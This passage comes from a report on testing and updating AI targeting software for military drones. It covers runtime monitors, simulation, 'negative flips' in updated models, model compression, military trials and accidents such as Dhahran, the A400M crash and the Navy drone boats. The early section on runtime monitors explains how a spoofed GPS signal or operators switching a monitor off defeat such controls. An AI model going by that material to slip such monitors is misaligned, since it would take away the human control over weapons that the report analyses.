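Monitors are most useful for limits that a simple program can check regardless of what the main software is doing, such as altitude, speed, remaining battery, the edge of the permitted area and whether an operator has enabled the weapon. The Lieber Institute article reports that American developers already build such monitors into combat-drone software, in line with an industry standard, ASTM F3269-21. If the monitor keeps a drone inside its area whatever the model outputs, the programme doesn't have to prove that from scratch for every new model, but it does have to confirm that the monitor still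 runs on time and receives correct data. A monitor that relies on GPS will allow a drone to leave its area if the enemy has falsified the signal.

**No simple monitor can catch every wrong but plausible target identification.** A tractor under a tarpaulin that the system identifies as a tank may be in the permitted area, about the right size and moving at a believable speed. To catch the mistake, the monitor would have to tell tractors from tanks, which would make it a second recognition model that needs the same testing and perhaps has the same weaknesses. A simple monitor can still reject a "tank" that is two metres long or travelling at 150 kilometres an hour, but an operator is also likely to believe the errors that pass such checks.

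A monitor that intervenes too often is also dangerous. If it wrongly orders one drone in 20 to return, a unit may lose the protection it was counting on, and its soldiers will look for a way to switch the monitor off. Testers therefore have to count false alarms as well as misses.

### Simulation, and whether the tests resemble combat

A computer that simulates ten engagements a second can run 300,000 in just over eight hours. Butler and Finelli accepted that faster-than-real-time testing could work for systems that rarely have to act, but doubted that it would help with flight controls, which process about ten inputs a second. They also pointed out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Simulation avoids some of the checking, because the correct answers, such as which vehicle is a tank, are already stored in the simulator.

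So testers can get overnight the numbers that the formula requires, but only for the simulated world. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment into a result for another. The difference between environments can be large, as it would be if a drone misidentified 1 vehicle in 1,000 in the open and 1 in 10 under netting.

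| Share of vehicles under netting | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| 1% (the test set) | 0.2% |
| 30% (the front) | 3.1% |
| 100% (an enemy who has noticed) | 10% |

The drone's software is the same in every row. Testing it on another million simulated vehicles, mixed in the same proportions as in the first row, would make the 0.2% figure more precise but no more relevant to the front.

Testers can respond by making the test harder than expected combat. Salako and colleagues say this is legitimate when each type of situation is realistic and the types that cause more failures appear more often in the test than they will in use. Testers then have good reason to expect that a drone that passes a test set with 60% netting will work at 30%. This inference fails if the enemy introduces something the testers never included, such as inflatable decoys with heaters inside, because changing the proportions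 of situations in a test can't account for a type that is missing.

Simulated test images bring a further risk if the same simulator produced the training images. The model may have learned how that simulator draws netting, and would then score well on its images even if it did poorly on real ones. To check for this, testers can fly a few hundred real missions, recreate them in the simulator and compare the errors case by case. The Lieber Institute article says that American combat-drone programmes are already collecting simulation logs, results from tests with real hardware and flight records that reviewers can examine together. If the simulator predicts 5 errors in 200 flights and the drone makes 20, the programme should not rely on its 300,000 simulated successes, and engineers should first look at the conditions in which the extra 15 errors occurred.

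## What experiments and trials show about updated systems

Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the updated model gets wrong. Negative flips can happen even when the overall score rises. A positive flip is an old mistake that the updated model corrects.

### How often a better model makes new mistakes

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) defined negative flips as inputs that the old model classifies correctly and the new one gets wrong. They measured them on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In one test, replacing a small network with a larger one cut the error rate from 30.24% to 25.85%. On the 50,000 test pictures, the larger network corrected about 4,640 errors but introduced about 2,445 new ones, a negative flip rate of 4.89%.

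They then varied what changed between the old model and the new one.

| What changed | Old error rate | New error rate | Pictures that went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the random starting point of training | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| A larger network | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% |
| Twice as many training pictures per category | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% |
| Twice as many categories | 19.30% | 23.65% | 8.05% |

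The first row is the most surprising, because the engineers changed nothing on purpose. Training reduces the average error, and many different sets of weights can make it about equally low while getting different pictures wrong. Ordinary training isn't designed to preserve the old model's correct answers. Starting from the old model's weights, the obvious way to retrain in hours, didn't prevent the flips either.

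The third row is closest to the case of the drone whose engineers add pictures of camouflage netting. The fourth is like teaching the drone to recognise a new type of truck. In that experiment, the researchers tested both models only on the original categories, so the result shows that learning 500 new categories made the network worse at the 500 it already knew. Five years later, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*. When they added categories to an ImageNet model, 9.15% of the pictures from the old categories went from right to wrong. A drone that learns to recognise an enemy supply truck may therefore get worse at recognising ambulances, and testing it only on the new truck wouldn't reveal this.

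Ordinary regression tests can also miss a loss of resistance to attack. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes "robustness negative flips", in which the old model withstood deliberate manipulation of an input but the new one does not. Both models may label the unaltered image correctly, so testers would have to repeat the attacks as well as the ordinary image tests.

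#### Training the new model to keep old successes

Engineers can reduce the number of flips if they accept a slightly higher overall error rate. Yan and colleagues added a training penalty that grows as the new model's scores move away from the old model's, and made it six times as heavy for pictures the old model had labelled correctly. With the larger network, this cut the flips from 4.89% to about 2.9% but raised the overall error rate from 25.85% to between 26.3% and 26.5%. On 50,000 pictures, that means about 1,000 fewer new errors, but about 240 to 340 more errors in total. This seems worthwhile if people have come to rely on the old model's successes, but not if the old model was failing on the front line.

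Averaging the answers of 16 networks worked better, cutting the flips to 1.64%. But the 16 networks had 409 million weights in total, compared with 25 million for the single network, and running all 16 is a lot for a cheap drone.

Ricci and colleagues designed a method for adding categories to an image-recognition model. During training, they add a bonus to the new categories' scores, so the model has to learn the old categories more firmly to compete. They remove the bonus before the model is used. The model also learns from the correct answers of the old model and of a separate new one. With this method, the share of pictures from the old categories that went from right to wrong after the update fell from 9.15% to about 6%. One version achieved this without raising the overall error rate.

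### Can anyone predict which answers will flip?

If a drone could detect its likely flips, it could refer those cases to the old model or to a person. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested this idea by comparing old and new versions of small open language models on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

Flips were common on hard questions. Moving from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised accuracy on a difficult multiple-choice test by 2.1 percentage points, but of the 1,245 questions the old model had answered correctly, the new one got 365 (29.3%) wrong. Yan's percentages count flips as a share of all the pictures, so they aren't directly comparable. As a share of all the questions, the language model's rate would be about 12%.

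The same update lost only 31 of 1,196 previously correct answers, or 2.6%, on school mathematics. Luck probably explains part of the difference. The models answered the multiple-choice questions without working through them and got fewer than half right, so some of the lost answers were presumably lucky guesses. This suggests that a drone's flips will be most common in smoke, at long range and under netting, where the old model was also close to guessing. A regression test using only clear daylight pictures would find few of them.

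On the multiple-choice test, Sheng and Lu scored each warning sign from 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, to 1, which is perfect. The new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 when they considered only questions that the old model had answered correctly. It scored between 0.59 and 0.63 without information about which of the old model's answers were correct, which would not be available to a machine in the field.

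Researchers also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. This produced a clear net gain in only one of three trials, because the old model got some cases wrong that the new one would have got right. Keeping the old version in a second storage slot is useful for rollback, but these results give little reason to think a drone could avoid the flips by switching between versions case by case.

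### What an update does to the people who rely on the system

Operators learn when to trust a machine. An update can make that knowledge out of date, even if the machine improves.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with a game for paid online workers. An AI assistant called Marvin judged whether objects were defective, and was right 80% of the time. Workers who accepted Marvin's answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have the correct answer computed, but earned nothing for doing so. Accepting every answer also earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning which objects Marvin tended to get wrong, such as blue squares.

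After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group of workers, the errors followed the same pattern as before. For a second group, they occurred in only part of the old pattern, such as on small blue squares. For a third group, the updated Marvin made errors on objects it had previously judged correctly.

Workers whose assistant, Marvin, received the compatible update did better than before. Those whose updated Marvin made new kinds of error did worse than workers who got no update, even though Marvin had become more accurate. They could have earned an average of 1 cent a round by accepting every recommendation (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), but they lost money while relearning when to trust Marvin.

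The size of the effect wouldn't carry over from an online game with coloured shapes to a weapon. But the workers in the game found out after every round whether they had been right, while a drone operator may never learn what was under a tarpaulin. Without that feedback, relearning after an update would take much longer, or might not happen.

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. They trained a model on 200 records to predict hospital deaths, then trained a new one on 5,000. The new model was clearly better overall, but it was correct on only 40% of the cases the old one had got right. With a different type of model on the same task, the figure was 76%. The full version of the work, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), proposes a penalty for new errors during retraining, much like the one Yan and colleagues later used. In the experiments,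 developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but a highly compatible model could be noticeably less accurate.

#### Showing an approver what has changed

People who judge an update also tend to assume that it helped. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the agent received an update that could make it better or worse, as participants had been told.

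One group received only a notice that the agent had changed. The others saw the old and new versions side by side on the board they had just corrected, on a random board, or on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. Participants who saw the board with the largest difference were significantly better at judging whether the update had helped, especially when it had made the agent worse.

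The result supports showing an approver the cases on which the old and new versions of a targeting model disagree most. A demonstration that the developer picked to show the improvement would be much less useful. The researchers had an advantage that a weapons programme lacks, because they could calculate the true score on every board. Software can find disagreements in unlabelled battlefield video, but a person still has to work out which version was right.

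### The model that testers score may not be the one that flies

Engineers often shrink a model to fit a drone's chip. Quantisation stores the model's numbers with fewer digits, for example as 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 values. Pruning removes parts of the network.

*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (November 2026) used four programs to convert trained image models for small devices. It counted a conversion as preserving accuracy if the change in accuracy, including the margin of error, stayed within one percentage point. Conversions that met this test still changed individual answers. Suppose a conversion changes 2% of a drone's answers but leaves its accuracy the same. Out of 10,000 vehicles, 200 would get a different label, and up to 100 of those could be new mistakes.

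In the conversions that kept their accuracy, the answers that changed were mostly ones where the full-size model's top two scores had been close. Testers could collect these borderline cases and run them through every new build. This doesn't work for a bad conversion, which also changes answers where the top score had a clear lead. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that the pattern would hold generally, but they reported that it didn't.

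The choice of sample pictures also matters, because an 8-bit converter typically uses a small set of them to decide how to round the network's numbers. For one network, drawing a different set reversed 46% of the changed answers that the researchers examined. Two builds from the same weights could therefore give different answers about the same vehicle if they were converted with different pictures. The release record should include the sample pictures and the model's version number.

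Compression can also reduce accuracy, and small models seem to lose the most. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* found that its 8-bit versions of MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, two designs meant to be efficient, lost accuracy. *A Comparative Study of CNN Optimization Methods for Edge AI* (2026) found a similar pattern with pruning.

| Network | Reduction in size | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
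|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (large) | 2.37 times | 1.86 |
| EfficientNet-B2 (small) | 1.20 times | 4.06 |
| MobileNet-V2 (small) | 1.38 times | 8.98 |

Unlike the large network, the small ones had very little spare capacity to remove. Further compression is therefore a greater concern for a programme that already uses a small model for its drones.

The changes are also uneven across cases. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which compressed networks matched the original's overall accuracy but behaved differently on a narrow subset of examples. If that subset were ambulances in poor light, testers couldn't detect the difference from the overall score.

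These results suggest that testers should run the regression test on the exact file the drones will carry, using the same type of chip. A fleet with two types of chip needs the test twice. The two groups of drones carry different converted models even though they may report the same version number, so a list of version numbers wouldn't reveal this form of version skew.

### Trials on military machines

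Military trials have mostly tested whether engineers can put new software on a real machine quickly and run it without an accident. Four American programmes have tested this with increasingly demanding software.

#### New programs on a U-2 in flight

In autumn 2020 the US Air Force changed software on a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, during a training flight near Beale Air Force Base in California. Engineers used Kubernetes to manage machine-learning programs on four of the aircraft's computers. Kubernetes keeps programs in separate packages and can replace one without stopping the others. The Air Force reported no harm to the flight or mission systems.

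The main protection was that the new programs were separate from the functions the pilot needed to stay in the air. The trial is good evidence that a well-separated program can be changed during a flight. It did not test changes to the flight controls, and the reported success was that the software ran, not that it recognised targets more accurately.

#### Changing flight-critical software on the X-62A

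DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tested AI programs on the X-62A, an F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. The programs flew the aircraft on 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period. The flights led up to mock dogfights with a crewed F-16, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. DARPA announced the results in April 2024.

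Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, but DARPA said they didn't need to during the dogfights. The teams raised the level of danger gradually, starting with defensive manoeuvres before allowing head-on passes.

These 21 flights are the strongest public evidence that engineers can repeatedly change software that controls an aircraft and keep flying it safely. They are much weaker evidence of how reliable any one version was. Even if a single version had flown all 21 without a dangerous failure, its failure rate could still have been as high as 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. Most versions flew far fewer flights because the software kept changing. The safety pilots on board were also expert test pilots who expected trouble, whereas a small drone has nobody on board and its operator may be watching several others.

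#### Faster retraining for underwater vehicles

Project AMMO focused on models that identify mines and other objects in sonar data from uncrewed underwater vehicles. The Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit brought in commercial tools to track data, retrain models and send them back to the vehicles. With these tools, an update that had taken about six months could reportedly be done in days.

The vehicles only search for mines, so a bad update wouldn't cause an attack, but it could cause them to miss a mine and endanger people on the next ship to pass. The main published measure is time saved, and an engineer would also want to know how many mines the models missed before and after. Going from two updates a year to perhaps fifty also creates many more opportunities for negative flips. If each new model loses even 1% of the objects the last one found, operators would have to adjust every week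 to a change in what the model misses.

#### Autonomy software for collaborative combat aircraft

The newest results come from uncrewed jets that the Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters. The Lieber Institute reports that in February 2026 the Air Force validated a set of common, government-owned interfaces on several of these jets. The interfaces let one company's autonomy software exchange data with another company's aircraft without special modifications.

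In the same month, Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software flew a General Atomics YFQ-42A for four hours. The software carried out high-level commands from an operator on the ground, who could intervene at any time. The later Northrop Grumman flight switched between three companies' software in mid-air.

Common interfaces should make updates easier to test, because engineers can replace the autonomy software without changing the aircraft's own systems. But new software that exchanges data successfully can still make bad decisions. An operator with a working link protected the Sidekick flight, so the flight offers little evidence about what the aircraft would do after losing the link. The Lieber Institute adds that frequent over-the-air updates make it harder to keep auditable records current, and that companies' secrecy about their algorithms limits what government reviewers can check.

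#### Who accepted the risk

Public accounts of these trials name the organisations that ran them more readily than the officials who approved each software version.

| Trial | Who ran it | What protected people | What the published results leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 | An Air Force software laboratory | A pilot on board, and separation from the flight controls | Accuracy of the new programs, enemy interference |
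| X-62A | DARPA and the Air Force Test Pilot School | Safety pilots, and a gradual increase in danger | Reliability of any one version, use without a pilot |
| AMMO | The Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit | Vehicles that search but don't attack | Mines missed before and after an update |
| Sidekick on the YFQ-42A | The Air Force programme and its contractors | A ground operator who could intervene | Behaviour without a link, mistakes about targets |

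This may not matter much for a research flight, since test organisations have their own safety reviews, but it would matter for routine updates. A unit that wanted to update its software as quickly as the X-62A's was updated would need to know who reviewed each change and what evidence the reviewer needed before approving it.

### A runtime monitor with a service record

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on fighter aircraft is probably the best evidence that a simple monitor can save lives in service. It has flown on American F-16s since 2014 and on F-35s since 2019.

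1. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began an automatic recovery now.
2. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain.
3. If the aircraft is about to lose its last chance to clear the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.
4. It hands control back to the pilot, who can also override it.

The designers' first priority was to do no harm, followed by not interfering with the pilot and then avoiding collisions. They put avoiding collisions last because pilots would switch off a system that took control during ordinary low flying. The system acts only at the last moment, which keeps false alarms rare.

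The system's makers credit it with saving at least a dozen F-16 pilots. The evidence is unusually clear in some cases. In a video the Air Force released in 2016, a student pilot passes out in a hard turn and the jet dives towards the ground. His instructor shouts at him to recover, and the system pulls the aircraft up. The student would almost certainly have died without it.

To calculate a failure rate, an analyst would need to know how often the system failed to act when it should have and how often it acted without need, as well as how many rescues it made. Nearly all of the rescues involved human errors, such as blackouts and disorientation. Autonomy software may fail differently, perhaps with a series of small, plausible corrections towards a hillside. The system would presumably still catch many of these, because it checks the aircraft's path regardless of who or what is flying. But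 a programme should test the system against the software's own errors before relying on its record with human pilots.

The record also took a long time to build. Engineers flew early versions of the system in the 1980s, decades before it entered service, and its function has stayed the same. An AI model that changes every week can benefit from a monitor like this, but the monitor's record is not evidence about the model itself.

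### How far the experiments and trials support each other

The laboratory experiments are better at isolating the effect of an update. Researchers can give the old and new models the same 50,000 pictures, so any difference in the answers comes from the models. They can repeat the experiment, and outsiders can check it. But most of the pictures show ordinary objects, and nobody was using decoys to exploit the new model's mistakes, so the exact rates of negative flips shouldn't be applied to a weapon. It is much safer to conclude that negative flips occur, because they appeared in experiments with photographs, hospital records and language models, and with several kinds of update.

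Trials expose updated software to weather, vibration, real radios and the limits of the onboard chip. But so much else changes between flights that a good result may have little to do with the update. Trials also consist of few runs under careful supervision, and the organisations that announce the results usually want the programme to continue. Failures take longer to become public, as with the Navy's uncrewed boats in 2025.

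Frequent updates make it harder to combine the two kinds of evidence. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Trends*, a software supplier describes a push for updates within months, weeks or even days, while General Atomics says it flies live tests at least monthly. At one flight a month and one release a day, about 29 of every 30 versions would never be tested in flight. Forterra, also quoted in the article, wants daily tests and says that proving reliability takes "millions of testing miles". General Atomics and Forterra both sell autonomous systems, but Forterra's point about the amount of testing agrees with the statistics.

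A modest trial could use the laboratory's method. Testers would drive tanks, tractors and ambulances across a range, under nets and in smoke, and record what the drone's camera saw. They would then run the old and new models on the same recordings, using the drone's own chip. If 4.89% of cases went from right to wrong with the new model, as in Yan's experiment, 60 independent views would give a 95% chance of catching at least one such error. About 200 views would produce around ten, and an official could check whether each one involved an ambulance.

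That trial would miss mistakes that only arise when the new model steers the drone somewhere the old one wouldn't have gone, so testers would also need some live flights. It would still cost far less than flying 3,000 clean missions, and testers could repeat the comparison for every release. The published results of the U-2, X-62A, AMMO and Sidekick trials don't include such a count.

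## Accidents in which an update, or the lack of one, played a part

Accident investigators trace failures back to their causes, so their reports can show in detail how a faulty or late update led to harm. The best-documented cases involve an air-defence battery, a transport aircraft and millions of office computers. Accidents with the US Navy's uncrewed boats are more recent, and the public knows much less about them. The same mistakes in installing, checking and delivering software could happen with a drone, although none of these cases involved a retrained targeting model.

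### Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that the strike also wounded 97 people and that no Patriot missile was fired to stop it.

The main public account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The auditors checked the Army's explanation against the software, down to individual machine instructions, and Army officials generally agreed with the facts in the report. Outsiders have rarely checked the cause of an accident involving military software so closely.

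When a Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where a Scud would be a moment later and searches only the range gate, a small window around that point. If the object appears there, the computer treats it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. If the range gate is in the wrong place, the computer finds nothing and the battery doesn't fire.

#### From one tick to 100 hours

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. The number 0.1 cannot be written exactly in binary, just as one third cannot in decimals. In a 1992 article, *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, Skeel calculated the error caused by storing 0.1 in 24 bits.

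1. The stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), or about 0.0999999046.
2. With each tick, the calculated time therefore fell behind by about 0.0000000954 seconds.
3. An hour has 36,000 ticks, so after one hour the calculated time was 0.0034 seconds behind.
4. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, it was 0.3433 seconds behind.

A Scud travels far in a third of a second. The table combines GAO's figures with the number of ticks and, for 1 and 100 hours, the percentage shift scaled in proportion to running time.

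| Hours running | Ticks | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) | Shift of the window (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 288,000 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20 |
| 20 | 720,000 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50 |
| 100 | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250 |

The 20% figure came from data Israeli forces recorded on their own Patriots, while the distances follow from the time error. The two agree if the window was about 275 metres across, since 55 metres is 20% of that and 137 metres is 50%. At a 50% shift, a Scud that should be in the middle of the window is at its edge, and Army officials told GAO that the Patriot can't track a Scud beyond that point. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its window had shifted by about two and a half times its own width.

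The distances assume a Scud flying at about 2,000 metres a second. GAO's text gives a lower speed, about 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the shift after 100 hours about 575 metres, still enough to put the Scud far outside the window.

#### A fix that engineers applied in only some places

Skeel noticed that the slow clock doesn't fully explain the failure. To track a missile, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, and if the clock is behind by almost the same amount at both pulses, the error nearly cancels. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about two millimetres.

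His further inquiries pointed to an earlier update. Engineers had modified the Patriot's software several times to handle fast ballistic missiles, and at least one change added a more accurate routine for converting clock time. The program needed the routine in about half a dozen places, but the engineers didn't insert it in all of them. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time for one pulse from a more accurate time for another, so the errors no longer cancelled and the full error of 0.3433 seconds went into the prediction.

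If Skeel is right, improving the conversion in only some places did more harm than leaving the old one everywhere would have. GAO confirms the time error and its effect but doesn't mention the missing calls to the new routine, and Skeel doesn't say who told him about them. His account is still persuasive because it explains why the errors didn't cancel.

Engineers could have found the fault by listing every place where the program converted clock time, as a change-impact analysis requires. A short regression test would probably have missed it, because the window moves only about 7 metres in the first hour. An endurance test would have exposed it, but the Patriot's designers had expected the system to run for only a few hours in one place. The Army ran an endurance test after the accident.

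#### Why the corrected software came a day late

- On 11 February, the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received the Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours.
- On 16 February, it released software that corrected the error.
- On 21 February, it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the window and told them that a software change was on its way.
- On 25 February, the Scud hit the barracks.
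- On 26 February, the corrected software arrived in Dhahran.

The engineers produced the correction in five days, but delivering it took ten. Army officials told GAO that arranging air and ground transport in wartime caused the delay. Crews also had to shut down their Patriot for at least one to two hours to install each new version. Dhahran is one of the best arguments for remote updates, because a data link could have eliminated most of the ten-day delivery time.

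But the crew could have avoided the failure even with the old software. Turning the computer off and on took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. If the crew had done this every eight hours, the window would have shifted by no more than about 20%, and the battery would have been off for about 0.3% of the time. The warning of 21 February went out at around the time the battery began its last run, but it didn't include a time limit. The project office could have calculated the limit from the Israeli data, since a 20% shift in eight hours implies a 50% shift in twenty. Officials didn't do the calculation because they assumed that nobody ran a Patriot for that long.

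American commanders also lacked their own data. They had portable recorders but chose not to connect them because they believed the recorders might make the system shut down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders used theirs, and the Army learned of the problem from the Israeli data.

The time error kept the battery from engaging the Scud, but nobody can show that the corrected software would have saved the 28 soldiers, because the Patriot might have fired and missed. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, and witnesses later told a congressional investigation that the success rate might have been below 10%.

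### Airbus A400M near Seville, 2015

On 9 May 2015, an A400M, a military transport aircraft with four propeller engines, crashed near Seville on a test flight before delivery to Turkey, killing four of the six people on board. Airbus workers had installed the engine software on the ground rather than over the air, but a remote update also has to replace software without losing the data it needs.

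The computer that controls each A400M engine needs a set of numbers specific to that engine, called torque calibration parameters, to interpret the engine's readings. *Spain plane crash may have been due to missing data*, a Reuters report published in the Irish Times the month after the crash, said investigators were examining whether the installation had wiped these numbers on three engines. Two years later, *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* (Hepher, 2017) reported on extracts from the Spanish military investigators' confidential findings, which confirmed the loss of data. Together, the two reports describe the following sequence.

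1. The software installation failed at first, and the failure wiped the data for three engines.
2. Workers loaded the software again, but the second upload didn't restore the missing files.
3. The cockpit gave no alert on the ground. By design, the first warning would come when the aircraft was 120 metres up.
4. After take-off, the computers for the three engines held their power at maximum because they could not interpret the readings.
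5. Air traffic controllers had told the crew to stay at 1,500 feet, so the crew reduced thrust. The three engines dropped to idle and stayed there.
6. With only one engine responding, the aircraft came down seconds later.

#### How much the published findings confirm

There is good public evidence of what the engines did, but less of why. Airbus released the main facts about the engines in a statement on 3 June 2015, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Airbus confirms engine failure on military plane crash in Spain* (2015). Airbus' *Statement regarding Accident Information Transmission (AIT) to A400M operators* notes that these findings were preliminary and that Airbus representatives had given the investigators technical advice. Manufacturers often help with investigations because they know the aircraft best, but in this case Airbus had also installed the software.

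| Claim | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Three engines froze after take-off and then stuck at idle, while the fourth responded | The investigators' analysis of the flight recorders, as quoted by Airbus |
| Somebody installed the engine software incorrectly | Public statements by Airbus |
| A failed installation wiped the data, and the next one didn't restore it | The confidential report, as described by Hepher |
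| Airbus and the regulator had received a warning in October 2014 | The same report |
| The power froze at maximum, and the crew then reduced it to obey controllers | Three unnamed people familiar with the inquiry |
| Airbus had no authority to install the software itself | Disputed |

Airbus soon described the crash as an assembly error. Three weeks after the crash, one of its executives said the aircraft had no structural fault but that there was a serious quality problem in final assembly, according to DW's *Did computer bug cause A400M crash?* (2015). AIN's *Faulty engine control software caused A400M crash* (2015) reports that the company said it had found no similar fault in any delivered aircraft and saw no reason for operators to ground them. Britain's Royal Air Force asked for more data before it would fly its two A400Ms again.

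According to the confidential report, Europrop International, the group that makes the engines, had warned Airbus and the European Aviation Safety Agency seven months before the accident that installation errors could erase engine data. It had also said that technicians might get no warning before take-off. Europrop's warning concerned human error, whereas the investigators classed the actual fault as technical. They still concluded that the precautions taken after the warning were insufficient and that it should have led to a fuller risk analysis.

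Europrop said its own staff should have loaded the software, using its own equipment. Airbus said military rules gave it the authority to load it, and that the software's design didn't meet its specifications, which Europrop denied. The A400M is a military aircraft with civil certification, so each company could cite a different set of rules. Spanish officials sided with Airbus. A programme can avoid this kind of dispute by naming in the contract who installs each update and who confirms that it worked.

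#### The check that would have caught it

After each installation, a technician or a program could have read the data back from all four engine control units and compared it with the expected values. Checking the software's version number would not have been enough, because the second upload may have installed the right version without the data it needed. Ten days after the crash, Airbus told operators to check each engine's control unit once before the next flight. The A400M could also have shown a warning on the ground or blocked takeoff when data was missing.

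Regulators had reviewed the late warning in 2014, when Airbus was introducing new engine software. According to The Irish Times, they accepted it because a failure was unlikely and the installation procedure included extra checks. "Nobody imagined a problem like this could happen to three engines," one person familiar with the programme told Reuters. The regulators' reasoning works for one engine, but the engines weren't independent, because the same people used the same equipment and procedure on all of them. If they had been independent, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its data, the chance of losing three or more would have been about 4 in a billion.

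The fallback behaviour depended on the same assumption, that the fault would affect only one engine at a time. Holding the power steady is reasonable when one engine sends meaningless readings and the other three work normally. When three engines sent meaningless readings at once, the crew lost control of most of the aircraft's thrust. A drone programme can test for this by removing the same file from several components at once, or from several drones in a group, and watching what the fallback does.

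Some experts thought the pilots could have ignored the air traffic controllers and climbed before adjusting engine power. The investigators found that nobody had trained the crew for this situation and that the aircraft's troubleshooting system didn't help them. Airbus said the pilots were qualified and highly experienced.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike published a root-cause analysis within three weeks of the outage. Its security program compared activity on a computer with patterns in files that the company often sent out. The faulty file used a new type of pattern with 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20.

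CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch because the test patterns accepted any value in the 21st and last field, so the program never had to read a value there. The first files released with the new type of pattern also accepted any value in that field, and they worked for months. The July file was the first to require a particular value there. An automated validator, designed on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values, approved the file. The program then tried to read the missing value without checking whether it existed.

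An automated gate can fail, as this one did, when it relies on the same wrong assumption as the file it checks. Loading the finished file onto a few ordinary Windows computers would have been a simple and better check, because they would almost certainly have crashed within minutes. Even a brief staged release would have contained the damage, because the fault appeared so quickly. CrowdStrike sent the file to everyone at once because it treated such files as routine data, and it promised staged releases afterwards.

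CrowdStrike had an interest in how people understood the outage, so its account should be treated with some caution. But outside researchers could test much of the explanation because the file was on millions of customers' machines. Outsiders can rarely test explanations of failures in a weapon's software this way.

### US Navy drone boats, 2025

The Navy's accidents happened while the Pentagon was trying to acquire thousands of drones quickly under its Replicator programme. Companies supplied autonomy software for boats that other companies had built. Tests off California in the summer of 2025 went wrong at least twice.

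#### A towboat capsizes

Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026), a blog post that reproduces a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes an accident in June near Port Hueneme. Support boats were towing several uncrewed boats out from a harbour. The uncrewed boats' engines were in neutral, and their autonomy software was supposed to stay off until they were well out to sea.

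A drone boat built by BlackSea Technologies and controlled by L3Harris software switched into autonomous mode while still tied to its towboat. The software had a rule to keep 80 metres away from every other object, which the drone presumably couldn't follow while attached to a tow rope. The drone sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the towboat, which capsized and threw its captain into the water. He had no means of taking control of the drone. It then turned and sped towards the overturned boat, for reasons that remain unclear, until another captain steered his vessel between them. A third boat picked up the towboat's captain, who escaped serious injury.

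A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that switched off the lock on autonomous mode. L3Harris said the operator wasn't its employee. The boats later got a physical button to block such commands and a clearer display of their current mode.

The message changed a safety setting over a data link but did not install a new version of the boat's software. If over-the-air updates include changes to settings, this was a very small one. Apparently no second person approved the message, and the boat accepted it despite being attached by rope to a crewed vessel. Testers would have found the problem if they had deliberately sent the wrong command to a boat under tow, with nobody nearby, in a rehearsal.

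#### A collision in July

A few weeks later, one drone boat stalled during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos and reported the collision on 20 August 2025. Saronic built one of the boats and BlackSea the other.

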